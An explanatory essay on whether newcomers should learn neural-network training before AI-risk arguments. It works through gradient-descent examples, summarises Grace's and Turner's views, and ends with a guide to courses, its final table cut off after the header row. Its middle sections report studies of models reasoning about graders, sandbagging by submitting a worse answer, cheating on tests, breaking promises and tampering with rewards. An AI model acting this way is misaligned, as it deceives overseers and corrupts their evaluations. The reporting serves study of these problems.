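# Learning how neural networks work before reading about AI risk: the case for it, the case against, and the introductory resources

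## How neural networks are trained, and what the arguments about AI risk claim

Deep learning is the method behind almost all of today's advanced AI systems, including the language models in chatbots and coding assistants. It produces neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. AI safety researchers study how such systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field developed around one family of arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, in particular by pursuing aims its makers did not intend.

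People in the field disagree about what newcomers should study first. Some recommend learning how deep learning works before reading the arguments about AI risk, because they think a reader without that knowledge cannot tell a sound argument from an outdated one. Others say that the arguments do not depend on the details of deep learning, or that a few hours of technical background is enough. To follow this disagreement, a reader needs a basic understanding of how neural networks are trained and what the risk arguments claim.

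### One step, with numbers

A neural network has adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes them until the network's outputs are close to the ones its makers want. A network with one parameter, w, is enough to show the whole procedure. It multiplies its input, x, by w to get its output. Suppose the training data contain one example, with input 2 and target output 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, which is 4 too low. The loss measures how far the output is from the target. Here it is the square of the error, which is 16.

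The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. For a squared error it equals twice the error times the input: 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger w gives a smaller loss. Gradient descent therefore moves w in the direction opposite to the gradient, by a distance that depends on a setting called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05 the step is

new w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

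The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. A learning rate of 0.3 would have moved w to 5.8 on the first step and raised the loss to 31.36, so developers choose the learning rate with some care.

A useful network has many more parameters. *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, a lesson on Grant Sanderson's mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, describes a network that learns to read handwritten digits without anyone writing a rule for telling a 4 from a 9. The network takes in the brightness of 784 pixels and has 13,002 parameters, and its loss is an average over tens of thousands of labelled images. The gradient is a list of 13,002 numbers, one for each parameter. The backpropagation algorithm computes this list by working backwards from the error at the output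 to every parameter that contributed to it. *What is backpropagation really doing?* (Sanderson and Pullen, 2017) explains that going through all the images for every step would take too long, so practitioners shuffle the data into small batches of perhaps 100 examples and take a step after each batch. This version is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

### What a low loss leaves open

The same loop trains networks with billions of parameters. Their makers can read the value of every parameter, test the network on examples held back from training, and forecast the loss of a large network from smaller ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes four models that differ almost tenfold in size but followed nearly identical loss curves once the team put the curves on a common scale.

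Different rules can fit the training data equally well, so the loss alone does not identify which one the network has learned. If the toy network is given a second parameter, b, its output becomes w times x plus b. Now w = 3 with b = 0 turns 2 into 6, and so does w = 1 with b = 4. Both have a loss of zero on the training data, but for an input of 10 the first gives 30 and the second 14. A network's behaviour on inputs that were not in its training data is called its generalisation, and it depends on the training method as well as the data. If w starts at 1 and b at 0, gradient descent with small steps ends at w = 2.6 and b = 0.8, a third solution, which gives 26.8 for an input of 10. The tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well is its inductive bias. It can be calculated by hand for the toy network, but nobody can do the equivalent for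 a large network, where researchers study it through experiments and partial theory.

The digit reader shows the gap in a real network. It classifies about 96% of new images correctly, according to 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*. Sanderson had explained its layered design by saying he hoped the early layers would pick out edges and the later ones loops and lines. When he inspected the trained parameters, he found loose, almost random-looking patterns, and when he fed the network random noise, it classified the noise as a 5 with high confidence. This is limited evidence, because the network is tiny, its design dates from the 1980s and 1990s, and its training data contained only centred digits. But current models produce surprises of the same general kind. *K2-Horizon* reports that extensive training on long tasks makes its small models prone to repeating themselves in loops,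 and that suppressing this required a further training stage built from the models' own looping outputs.

### How a language model gets made

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is turned into a list of numbers. In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the list has 6,144 entries and passes through 61 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list using information from the lists for earlier tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". A second component then transforms each list separately. At the end, the network assigns each of the about 250,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers keep changing parts of this design. *DeepSeek-V4*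 (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, describes a new form of attention for very long texts, but the model is still a transformer. Introductory material was slow to cover transformers. The chapters on gradient descent and backpropagation in 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* date from 2017, and those on transformers and attention from 2024.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; if it was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. Gradient descent on this loss gives the model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific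 writing. Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant, because a pretrained model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question.

Developers therefore train the model further on demonstrations of good answers, with the same kind of loss, and then usually turn to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces a whole answer or series of actions, which is scored rather than compared token by token with a correct answer, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's judgements, or more often from a second model that has learned to predict those judgements. This takes a lot of human labelling. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a replacement in which the model grades answers against written criteria, with only a small set of human annotations. *Arcee Trinity Large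 Technical Report* (2026) describes using an objective check to supply the score where one exists and a learned reward model elsewhere.

The newest part of the process is reinforcement learning on long tasks. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team trained separate specialists in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each specialist acted in an environment such as a search engine, a simulated user or a sandbox (an isolated computer), and a verifier scored the outcome. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another large model, describes training on long interactions to improve planning and self-correction. This kind of training matters for the risk arguments because a score based only on the outcome doesn't constrain how the model reaches it, and because success over many steps requires something that at least resembles pursuing a goal. Training a network to predict the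 next word of a web page puts much less direct pressure on it to do that.

These later stages take much less time than base training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code along with the model. Base training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and everything after it took about 9 days. The total cost was about $2.75 million at market rates.

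### The basic case, as Katja Grace sets it out

Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, wrote one of the clearest short statements of the risk argument to criticize it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) starts from superhuman systems, which she defines as systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and sets out the case in three claims.

The first claim is that any such system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is useful, so there is a financial incentive to build systems that have it. Training may also produce it even if nobody intends it to. According to coherence arguments, a system with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards and so has a reason to make itself more consistent, which would make a weakly goal-directed system strongly goal-directed.

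The next claim is that the goals will be bad, about as bad by human standards as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human values usefully, and getting them slightly wrong may be as bad as getting them very wrong. Harmful goals can also be useful for a while. For example, a system whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had the means to pursue revenue at everyone else's expense. Even if people agreed on an acceptable goal, they would have no reliable way to give it to a system, because training may instil a different one.

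The last claim is that systems with bad goals would be able to take control of the future. They might do so quickly, through new technology or a cycle in which AI improves AI, or slowly, by accumulating money and influence faster than people can.

The arguments about AI risk rely heavily on three ideas. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any goal. It counters the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself what is worth wanting. But it is a claim about what is possible, and on its own it can't be used to predict which goals a given training method will produce.

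Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Grace illustrates how this can lead to conflict with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but they compete for energy if either project might fail for lack of it. She also notes that although ruling the universe would help her a little in finding a good romance, she never considers it because it would be so difficult and take so many resources. Whether seizing power is a sensible step towards a goal depends on how hard it is, so anyone making the argument has to show that it would be far easier for an AI system than for a person.

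Scheming, also called deceptive alignment, is behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. ("Alignment" is getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.) Suppose a system has acquired an unintended goal and also represents the fact that it is in training. If it acts openly on that goal, it gets a low score and gradient descent changes it, whereas if it acts as its makers wish, it gets a high score and the goal survives. Grace gives scheming as one reason a system's values might end up arbitrarily far from the intended ones, where ordinary errors of fit would leave them close. A schemer and an honest system could have the same loss, as the two solutions of the toy network did, so the loss alone can't determine which of them training tends to find. The counting argument is one attempt to settle this, based on how many possible systems of each kind would fit the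 data.

Grace finds gaps at every stage of the argument, some of which concern what training produces. "Goal-directed" can describe anything from a thermostat to a perfect maximiser of some quantity, and an interest in controlling everything follows only towards the maximiser end. She could imagine a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of if-then reflexes, without ever looking for new ways to do it. She guessed that training in 2022 produced something closer to that, but said she did not know. Other gaps have nothing to do with neural networks. She argues that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, and much less from individual brilliance, so we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to achieve what a whole society can. She also notes that corporations have not ended the world, even though most of the argument still works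 if "AI system" is replaced with "corporation".

Grace's first claim has gained support since she wrote. She sketched one future in which the argument fails, where most demand is for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of the time, which transform an input and stop. Developers have instead trained models to act. The *K2-Horizon* report describes all six of its models, down to one small enough for a phone, as designed for agentic tasks, in which the model takes actions by itself. A shorter version of the case, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, begins by simply stating that humans will build systems that autonomously pursue goals. Grace's objection about the range still applies, because an agent that books flights or repairs software may be far from the end of the range that the argument requires. She wrote in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern,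 but that she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight".

### Why the order of learning became a question

The arguments about AI risk predate the technology people now apply them to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought them to a wide public in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published after deep learning had begun to win image-recognition contests but three years before the transformer. Bostrom treated artificial intelligence as one of several routes to superhuman minds, alongside brain emulation and the biological enhancement of people. He reasoned about intelligent agents in general because nobody knew which design would succeed. Newcomers still encounter the book or its vocabulary, including "orthogonality" and "instrumental convergence".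 Some practitioners claim that the book contains errors about the kind of system that did succeed.

Grace gives a good example of how an old text can mislead. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, argued that human value is fragile. In his view, if a description of what people want left out one component, such as their dislike of boredom, the best possible future according to that description might be a single pleasant moment repeated for ever. Grace answers that a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Networks that learn from examples do not make that sort of mistake, and the faces they generate have noses. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to what people planned to do in 2009, and that they kept the conclusion without revising it for deep learning.

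Knowing some deep learning clearly helps a reader see that point, but it doesn't settle the matter. A commenter on Grace's essay objected that a photograph shows a face directly, whereas a network would have to infer values from behaviour, which is full of mistakes and accidents. A network could also model human values without pursuing them, and a scheming one would need to model them rather well. So the 2009 argument has a weak version, which the technology has made outdated, and a stronger later version about what training instils. A newcomer who reads only the old text may accept or reject the whole concern based on the weak version.

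Hendrycks (2024) writes in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* that it is "essential to understand the technology itself" to understand the risks. His reading list separates introductory resources, including the 3Blue1Brown lessons, from reference works for advanced readers. This separation suggests that learners want the knowledge for different purposes, a point often missing from advice to learn about neural networks first.

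Some readers want to judge the arguments about whether the risk is real and how large it is. They have to recognise when a premise is a claim about training and have some idea whether it is true. It is not obvious that this requires being able to derive backpropagation. Most of the disagreement about whether to learn how neural networks work before reading about AI risk concerns these readers.

Another person wants to do technical research. Anyone who plans to train networks, study their inner workings or test them for scheming will eventually need the mathematics and programming, whether or not Grace's three claims are right. This person only has to decide whether to read the risk arguments before, after or alongside the technical material. That order will influence which research problems seem worth the effort.

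Someone who plans to work on policy needs a different selection again. A rule might apply to a model once its training has used a certain amount of computing power. Pretraining accounts for most of that computation, but the stages that turn a text predictor into a reasoner took only about 9 of 56 days in the timetable given by Ettinger and colleagues. A developer could therefore add important abilities to an existing model while adding little to its total computation. To understand this, an official needs to know what the stages are and what each one contributes, but doesn't need calculus.

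## The case for learning how neural networks work first

People who tell newcomers to study neural networks first have several reasons, and a reader can accept some without accepting all of them. One is that the risk arguments use everyday words, such as "reward" and "goal", for technical quantities, which can mislead readers who don't know the technical meanings. Another is that some premises are claims about what training produces, which a reader needs technical knowledge to check. A third is the worry that newcomers who read the conclusion first will let it influence how they judge the technology. The last is that technical knowledge makes people useful and credible whatever they end up believing about the risk.

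### What a reward does to a network

The fullest example of a misleading word comes from Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. His essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, disputes a passage on page 253 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that "seeks to maximize a reward signal". He argues that once such a system became intelligent enough, it would have a reason to take over the signal and set it as high as possible, a failure that researchers call wireheading. He concluded that reinforcement learning looked unpromising. Turner calls this nonsense. He says that nobody has ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward, and that the approach Bostrom dismissed became the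 best available tool for making language models behave as their makers intend.

Turner's case rests on the formula that changes the parameters. In the common family of policy-gradient methods, the network gives each possible action a probability, takes one of them and gets a reward, which is a number. The advantage is that reward minus the reward one would have expected, for instance the average over several attempts at the same task. The update is then

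change in parameters = learning rate × advantage × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. A network with two actions, A and B, is enough to show what the other two factors do. It has one parameter for each action, and both start at 0. The softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum, so A and B each start with a probability of 0.50.

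Suppose the network takes action A, the advantage is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. For softmax, the gradient of the log-probability of A is 0.5 for A's parameter and −0.5 for B's. A's parameter rises to 0.05, B's falls to −0.05, and the probability of A goes from 0.50 to about 0.525. With an advantage of 2, the parameters move twice as far and the probability reaches about 0.55. An advantage of 1 with a learning rate of 0.2 has the same effect, which is why Turner describes reward as, roughly, a control on the learning rate. An advantage of −1 with the original learning rate lowers the probability to about 0.475.

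So the reward sets the size of the step and whether it makes the action more or less likely. The formula doesn't imply that the model wants the reward, and the network doesn't even need to receive it as an input. Contrary to the everyday meaning of the word, a rewarded answer can also become less likely. If an answer gets a reward of 0.9 when the average for that task is 0.95, its advantage is negative and the update makes it less likely. In an earlier essay, from 2022, Turner suggested replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", arguing that nobody would assume an intelligent machine must want a cognition-updater.

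Technical papers do say that reinforcement learning maximises reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives the standard statement for RLHF, in which θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a prompt, y for the model's response and r for the reward:

maximise over θ the expected value of r(x, y)

Averaged over many samples, policy-gradient steps move θ in the direction that raises the expected reward. But the training algorithm does the maximising, by adjusting θ. The trained model produces y, and the formula doesn't specify how. *Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between a success metric, which measures how well an agent did, and a target state, which the agent acts to bring about. People keep learning while they act, whereas a model whose training has ended acts without further changes to θ.

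Turner adds that training for reward also trains for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, the training favours agents that seek red things as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people care about many other things.

He says that because of the mistake he spent thousands of hours proving theorems about why optimal agents would seek power, and he thinks the whole field lost tens of thousands of researcher-hours. These are one person's estimates, but they show what he thinks is at stake for a newcomer, who might choose a research problem because of what a word suggests.

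Some readers thought the essay was unfair to Bostrom, because *Superintelligence* describes a specific kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program gradually learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation, as backgammon programs do. Such a program does choose its moves by predicted reward. Others raised DeepMind's AlphaZero, which searches through possible continuations of a game. Turner denies that reward is the target even there, though by then he had added a note limiting his 2022 essay to policy-gradient methods of the kind in the example above. The fairer criticism is probably that Bostrom generalised from some kinds of reinforcement learning to all of them. A newcomer could not follow this exchange without knowing that there are several kinds of reinforcement learning.

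### What the formula leaves open

Under this formula, a trained model could still come to pursue its reward. Suppose that, while producing an answer, a network predicts what the grader is likely to look for, and this helps it score well. The update then strengthens whatever led to that answer, including the process that made the prediction. After enough of these updates, the network may predict the grader habitually, even in situations its developers never thought about. Turner grants that humans are some evidence for this, since their brains seem to learn partly by reinforcement and they often care about something close to their own reward. He calls this the strongest argument he knows for the opposing view.

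In 2022, Turner thought that a system would have no concept of reward early in training, so there would be no thoughts about reward to strengthen. By the time it understood how its training worked, it would already have other aims, such as putting rubbish in the bin, and would not give them up for a higher reward. He has since withdrawn part of this argument. A language model learns about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning (RL) during pretraining, before it receives any reward. Turner wrote that he did not yet deeply understand language models in 2022, and that he now considers it more likely that RL could strengthen reward-seeking.

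He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not, by itself, produce what he calls a reward optimizer. His test for being wrong is demanding. The model would have to be given a clear choice between getting a higher reward without completing the task and completing the task without the reward, and choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Most of what people call reward hacking doesn't meet this standard, because the model is finding unintended ways to satisfy the scoring, for example by writing the expected answers to a program's tests directly into the code. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

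The 2024 essay also has a narrower scope than its title suggests. It covers pretraining followed by light RLHF, and explicitly excludes training meant to make a model act autonomously. When a reader asked about models trained for a very long time on the outcomes of varied tasks, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency. Such training is much closer to how developers now train their leading models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a primer, says that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning became central between 2024 and 2026, in systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

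### Models that work out how they are graded

The newer training has produced evidence that Turner did not have. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. The paper examines the reasoning that OpenAI's model o3 wrote out at successive points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, graders or monitors that are not part of the task as described. It became more common as training went on, in tests of both alignment and ability. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tests. The increase also appeared where the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same,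 so it was not simply a result of the model writing more.

This is evidence that models think about their graders, but only weak evidence that they care about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell from the written reasoning why the model took its misaligned actions. The behaviour was also rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. In one test, which pressures the model to falsify safety records, the rate fell from 54.9% late in this stage of training to 2.7% in the released model. The researchers could not yet say whether the model had stopped reasoning in this way or had stopped writing it down. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that almost any exchange touching on reward led to extremely long reasoning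 about the environment's real purpose. It also leaves open whether the model valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't depend on what the model writes. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore generated thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then behave differently, each favouring what it learned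 the grader rewards, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

The first tests involved trivial choices, such as whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones did, though the increase was doubtful on some of the tests. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority.

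The team then tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so most of the difference came from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. It could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about how it would be scored.

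There are signs of the same thing elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of its model Claude Mythos, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a test and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. They also report that the testing organisation METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. But cheating is not the same as reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip", which it can do from habit without thinking about a reward.

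Turner's reading of the formula still holds, since it is a matter of mathematics, and so does his point that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. The results also fall short of his test, because a model that breaks a promise to finish a task has still finished the task, and o3 did not tamper with the grader. The closest match is a single transcript in which the user asks for an odd number, a stray piece of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. The researchers picked it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But Turner expected reward to be at most a secondary motive, which now looks doubtful for models late in this kind of training. The versions of o3 in the study had not yet had any safety training, and the tests involved coding, so the result may not hold for released models in everyday use.

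People who work closely with these models disagree about that last point. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 LessWrong post, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author complains that Claude Opus readily agrees that a user dislikes work that only looks finished, then keeps producing it. A model pursuing the user's approval would stop, so this looks like a habit left over from training, which is close to how Turner thinks about reward. A researcher behind the metagaming study replied that evidence from many models now suggests more adaptable behaviour. The author accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but disputed how far this explains their behaviour in everyday use. One model could easily show both kinds of behaviour, with flexible reward-pursuit more likely on tasks that resemble those it was trained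 on.

### Premises that are claims about training

The case for technical study gets stronger when the disputed premise is about training itself. Turner discusses a well-known OpenAI experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles because it scored points that way. People have used it to illustrate the danger that a future AI will set out to maximise its reward. Turner objects that training directly reinforced the boat for circling, whereas the feared AI would have to arrive at the plan to maximise reward without having been reinforced for it. Whether an AI would do that is a question about generalisation, and the boat experiment provides little evidence about it. A reader who knows how training updates a network can quickly see the difference between the two cases, which otherwise look like the same problem at different scales.

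The same knowledge helps readers avoid relying too heavily on Turner. A reader with this knowledge who found his 2024 essay reassuring about AI in general would notice that "pretraining plus light RLHF" doesn't describe recent models such as K2-Horizon, which are trained on long tasks. The essay mainly targets the counting argument for scheming, which is also a claim about which solutions gradient descent tends to find. And a reader who takes the 87% figure for the rate at which ChatGPT breaks promises can be badly misled.

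Trusting an expert instead works less well than usual here, because the experts disagree about these premises and some have changed their minds within three years. Still, some premises are easier to check than others. The distinction between the boat and the feared AI takes a few minutes to explain, but judging whether Højmark and colleagues have ruled out other explanations for their trend takes experience with such experiments.

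### Meeting the conclusion first

The argument about order is more psychological. Someone who first reads that advanced AI will probably deceive its makers, and only then learns how training works, may fit each new fact into that story. Turner thinks this happened to the field. He says he had to rework much of his view of alignment from scratch once he found the errors, and he suspects that the old ideas still influence which problems people choose, even people who never accepted them. He made the accusation more sharply in a short LessWrong post in December 2023, claiming that talk of alignment being hard does not come from models of how machine learning works at all. The post is a pastiche of an older essay, so it is better read as a provocation than as a finding about what worried researchers know.

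The evidence for this argument is mostly autobiographical, and the effect can run in the other direction. *Neural networks mystify me* (2023) is a blog post by someone relearning the basics after ChatGPT appeared. He had heard about neural networks as an undergraduate in the early 2000s, when people dismissed them as a warmed-over version of behaviourism, unlikely to be useful for much. He accepted this view, which turned out to be far too dismissive, and the new systems surprised him. He then stepped back and learned as much as he could before forming an opinion, as this argument recommends.

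Learning the technology first doesn't remove a person's starting assumptions either. In the discussion under *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, both sides know the technology well and have read the same transcripts, but one still accuses the other of defending a prior belief. Their technical knowledge at most makes the argument more specific.

### Being useful and being believed

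The remaining argument applies whoever is right about the risk, because a person who can train and test models can help to find out. To measure reward-seeking in o3, Højmark and colleagues had to train 36 altered copies of each version they studied and check that their method gave the right answer on models whose preferences they had planted themselves. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated needs the same skills to show it. If a newcomer's views change after two years, these skills will still be more useful than detailed knowledge of one school's arguments.

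Credibility matters most when the argument reaches people outside the field. In 2024 Turner quoted a complaint by several members of the US Congress that findings in AI safety research are often self-referential and lack the quality that comes from criticism by subject experts. Sympathetic readers want outside expertise too. In one comment on *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, an essay that disputes one of the best-known pessimists, a reader asks for more posts by people with backgrounds in machine learning, especially those outside the AI safety community. This reader wanted independence as much as expertise, and a newcomer who studies machine learning in order to be persuasive about AI risk gains only the expertise.

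### What the advice costs

The obvious drawback of learning how neural networks work first is the time it takes. *Neural networks mystify me* reports that school-level algebra and calculus were enough for most of what its author was learning, but after spending much of a week off on the basics, he expected to need at least a year before he had a view. Someone with a job would spend that year without an opinion on a question that may be urgent. The technology also changes in the meantime. Someone who studied for a year from April 2023 would have finished before OpenAI released o1, and so before the kind of training that now matters most to the dispute about reward was widely known.

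How serious this is depends on which of the four arguments a person accepts. Explaining the point about the word "reward" takes one formula and a two-action example, which a patient reader can follow in an hour. Checking claims about what training produces takes longer, and doing research takes years.

The other disadvantage, which is harder to measure, is that students pick up a field's attitudes along with its methods. A newcomer who spends a year among people who build these systems may come to believe that worrying about catastrophe is naive, or in some laboratories that it is obviously right, without hearing an argument for either view. If meeting Bostrom's conclusion first can bias a reader, so can this. Turner's idea that trained agents try to maximise reward came from inside the field. He has said that he believed it even after a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning,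 and that many of its textbooks and authorities state it confidently, with almost no evidence.

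## What the technical courses and textbooks teach

The best-known introductions to deep learning are meant to explain the technology or train engineers, and none is part of the debate about AI risk. They range from a few hours of animated video to a Stanford course with five large programming assignments. A newcomer who only wants to judge the risk arguments can get much of the benefit from the shorter ones.

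### Videos and a popular book

3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, the source of the digit reader described earlier, is the least demanding. Five of its nine lessons are from 2017, including a separate one on the calculus. The other four, from 2024, are about language models, including how a model might store facts. Viewers don't build anything, and no lesson is about reinforcement learning.

*Why Machines Learn* (2024), by the science journalist and former software engineer Anil Ananthaswamy, has less about current systems and more mathematics. In *How Did We Get Here?*, an article about the book, Ananthaswamy explains that he kept the equations that popular science usually leaves out. He thinks anyone who has studied calculus, algebra and trigonometry can follow them.

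He wanted to write the book because of a proof about the perceptron, an artificial neuron that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. A perceptron learns to separate two groups of data points, such as images of zeros and images of nines, with a straight line. The proof shows that if any such line exists, Rosenblatt's algorithm will find one in a finite time. Usually many lines separate the two groups, and they classify some new points differently. The proof doesn't identify which line the perceptron will find, so even this simple machine can fit its data perfectly and still misclassify new points.

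Ananthaswamy also argues that policymakers, teachers and science communicators must understand the mathematics for society to regulate AI well. That is probably too much to expect of officials. His article gives no example of a rule that failed because its drafters didn't understand the mathematics.

### Courses built around writing code

Jeremy Howard's *Practical Deep Learning* (2022) is a free course for people with about a year of coding experience and school mathematics. Howard, who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, gives students a complete working network at the start and explains its parts later. By the end of the second of nine lessons, students have trained a model on data they collected themselves and put the model online. They then adapt a transformer to find similar concepts in patent applications, and write stochastic gradient descent and a training loop from scratch.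 A second part, of more than 30 hours, leads up to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Howard's list of topics for the first part doesn't include reinforcement learning.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who also directed AI at Tesla, begins his course *Neural Networks: Zero to Hero* with the parts of a neural network. The course assumes solid Python and introductory mathematics, such as knowing what a derivative is. Its eight lectures last about 14.5 hours. *The Zero-to-Hero Lecture Arc*, a reading map for the series, lists a ninth lecture, which reproduces OpenAI's GPT-2, and gives a total of about 30 hours. The higher figure may be more useful for planning, because a learner who writes the code along with the videos will need far longer than their running time.

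Karpathy has since published two smaller projects. The first, nanochat, is a complete program for making a chatbot, in about 8,000 lines of code. He called it the "best ChatGPT $100 can buy", as Goldman reported in *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?* (2025). According to Willison's *nanochat* (2025), training takes four hours on eight rented processors that together cost around $24 an hour, and a sample conversation with the resulting chatbot is almost coherent. The second project, *microgpt* (February 2026), is much simpler, training and running a tiny transformer in 200 lines of Python without any outside software library.

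### Textbooks and a university course

Michael Nielsen's free online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, in which readers write a short program that recognises handwritten digits, was for years a common next step after the videos. Nielsen has now withdrawn it. In a notice on the book's site dated November 2026, he writes that the leading laboratories have moved much faster than he expected and are knowingly endangering humanity, and that he doesn't want to help train people to contribute to their work. A course that prepares people to check claims about AI also prepares them to build it, and its author can't choose which they will do. Advice to newcomers rarely considers this drawback. Withdrawing one textbook probably has a tiny effect, and Nielsen himself describes any help it gave as very small.

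Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep Learning* (2016) is the standard older textbook and is free to read in full online. It was published a year before the transformer was introduced, so it doesn't cover that architecture. According to its introduction, the book is mainly for university students and for software engineers with no background in machine learning or statistics. The engineers will need some patience, because the book opens with a part on applied mathematics and is 800 pages long, according to Open Tech Book's catalogue.

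Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* is now the more useful choice for someone who wants a single textbook. It covers transformers and comes with notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code) in which readers build simple versions of the models. The bookseller Porchlight Books lists it as 544 pages long, published in December 2023, and requiring a basic background in applied mathematics. The book's free online repository last changed in April 2026. Christopher and Hugh Bishop's *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts*, from about the same time, also has a chapter on transformers.

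The most demanding introduction here is CS336, a Stanford course in which students build a language model from scratch. Percy Liang and Tatsu Hashimoto taught it most recently in spring 2026, and the recordings are on YouTube. Students should already know Python well, along with the programming library PyTorch, university calculus, linear algebra, probability and the basics of machine learning. They write at least ten times as much code as in most other AI classes. Anyone following at home has to rent a processor, which cost roughly $5 to $7.50 an hour in March 2026. Liang and Hashimoto forbid students to have a chatbot solve the assignments. They also strongly encourage students to switch off AI autocomplete, which they have found makes it much harder to engage deeply with the material. This is good advice for any learner, because coding assistants could now finish most of the exercises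 in these courses.

| Introduction | Latest version | What it assumes | Length | What the learner builds | Transformers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
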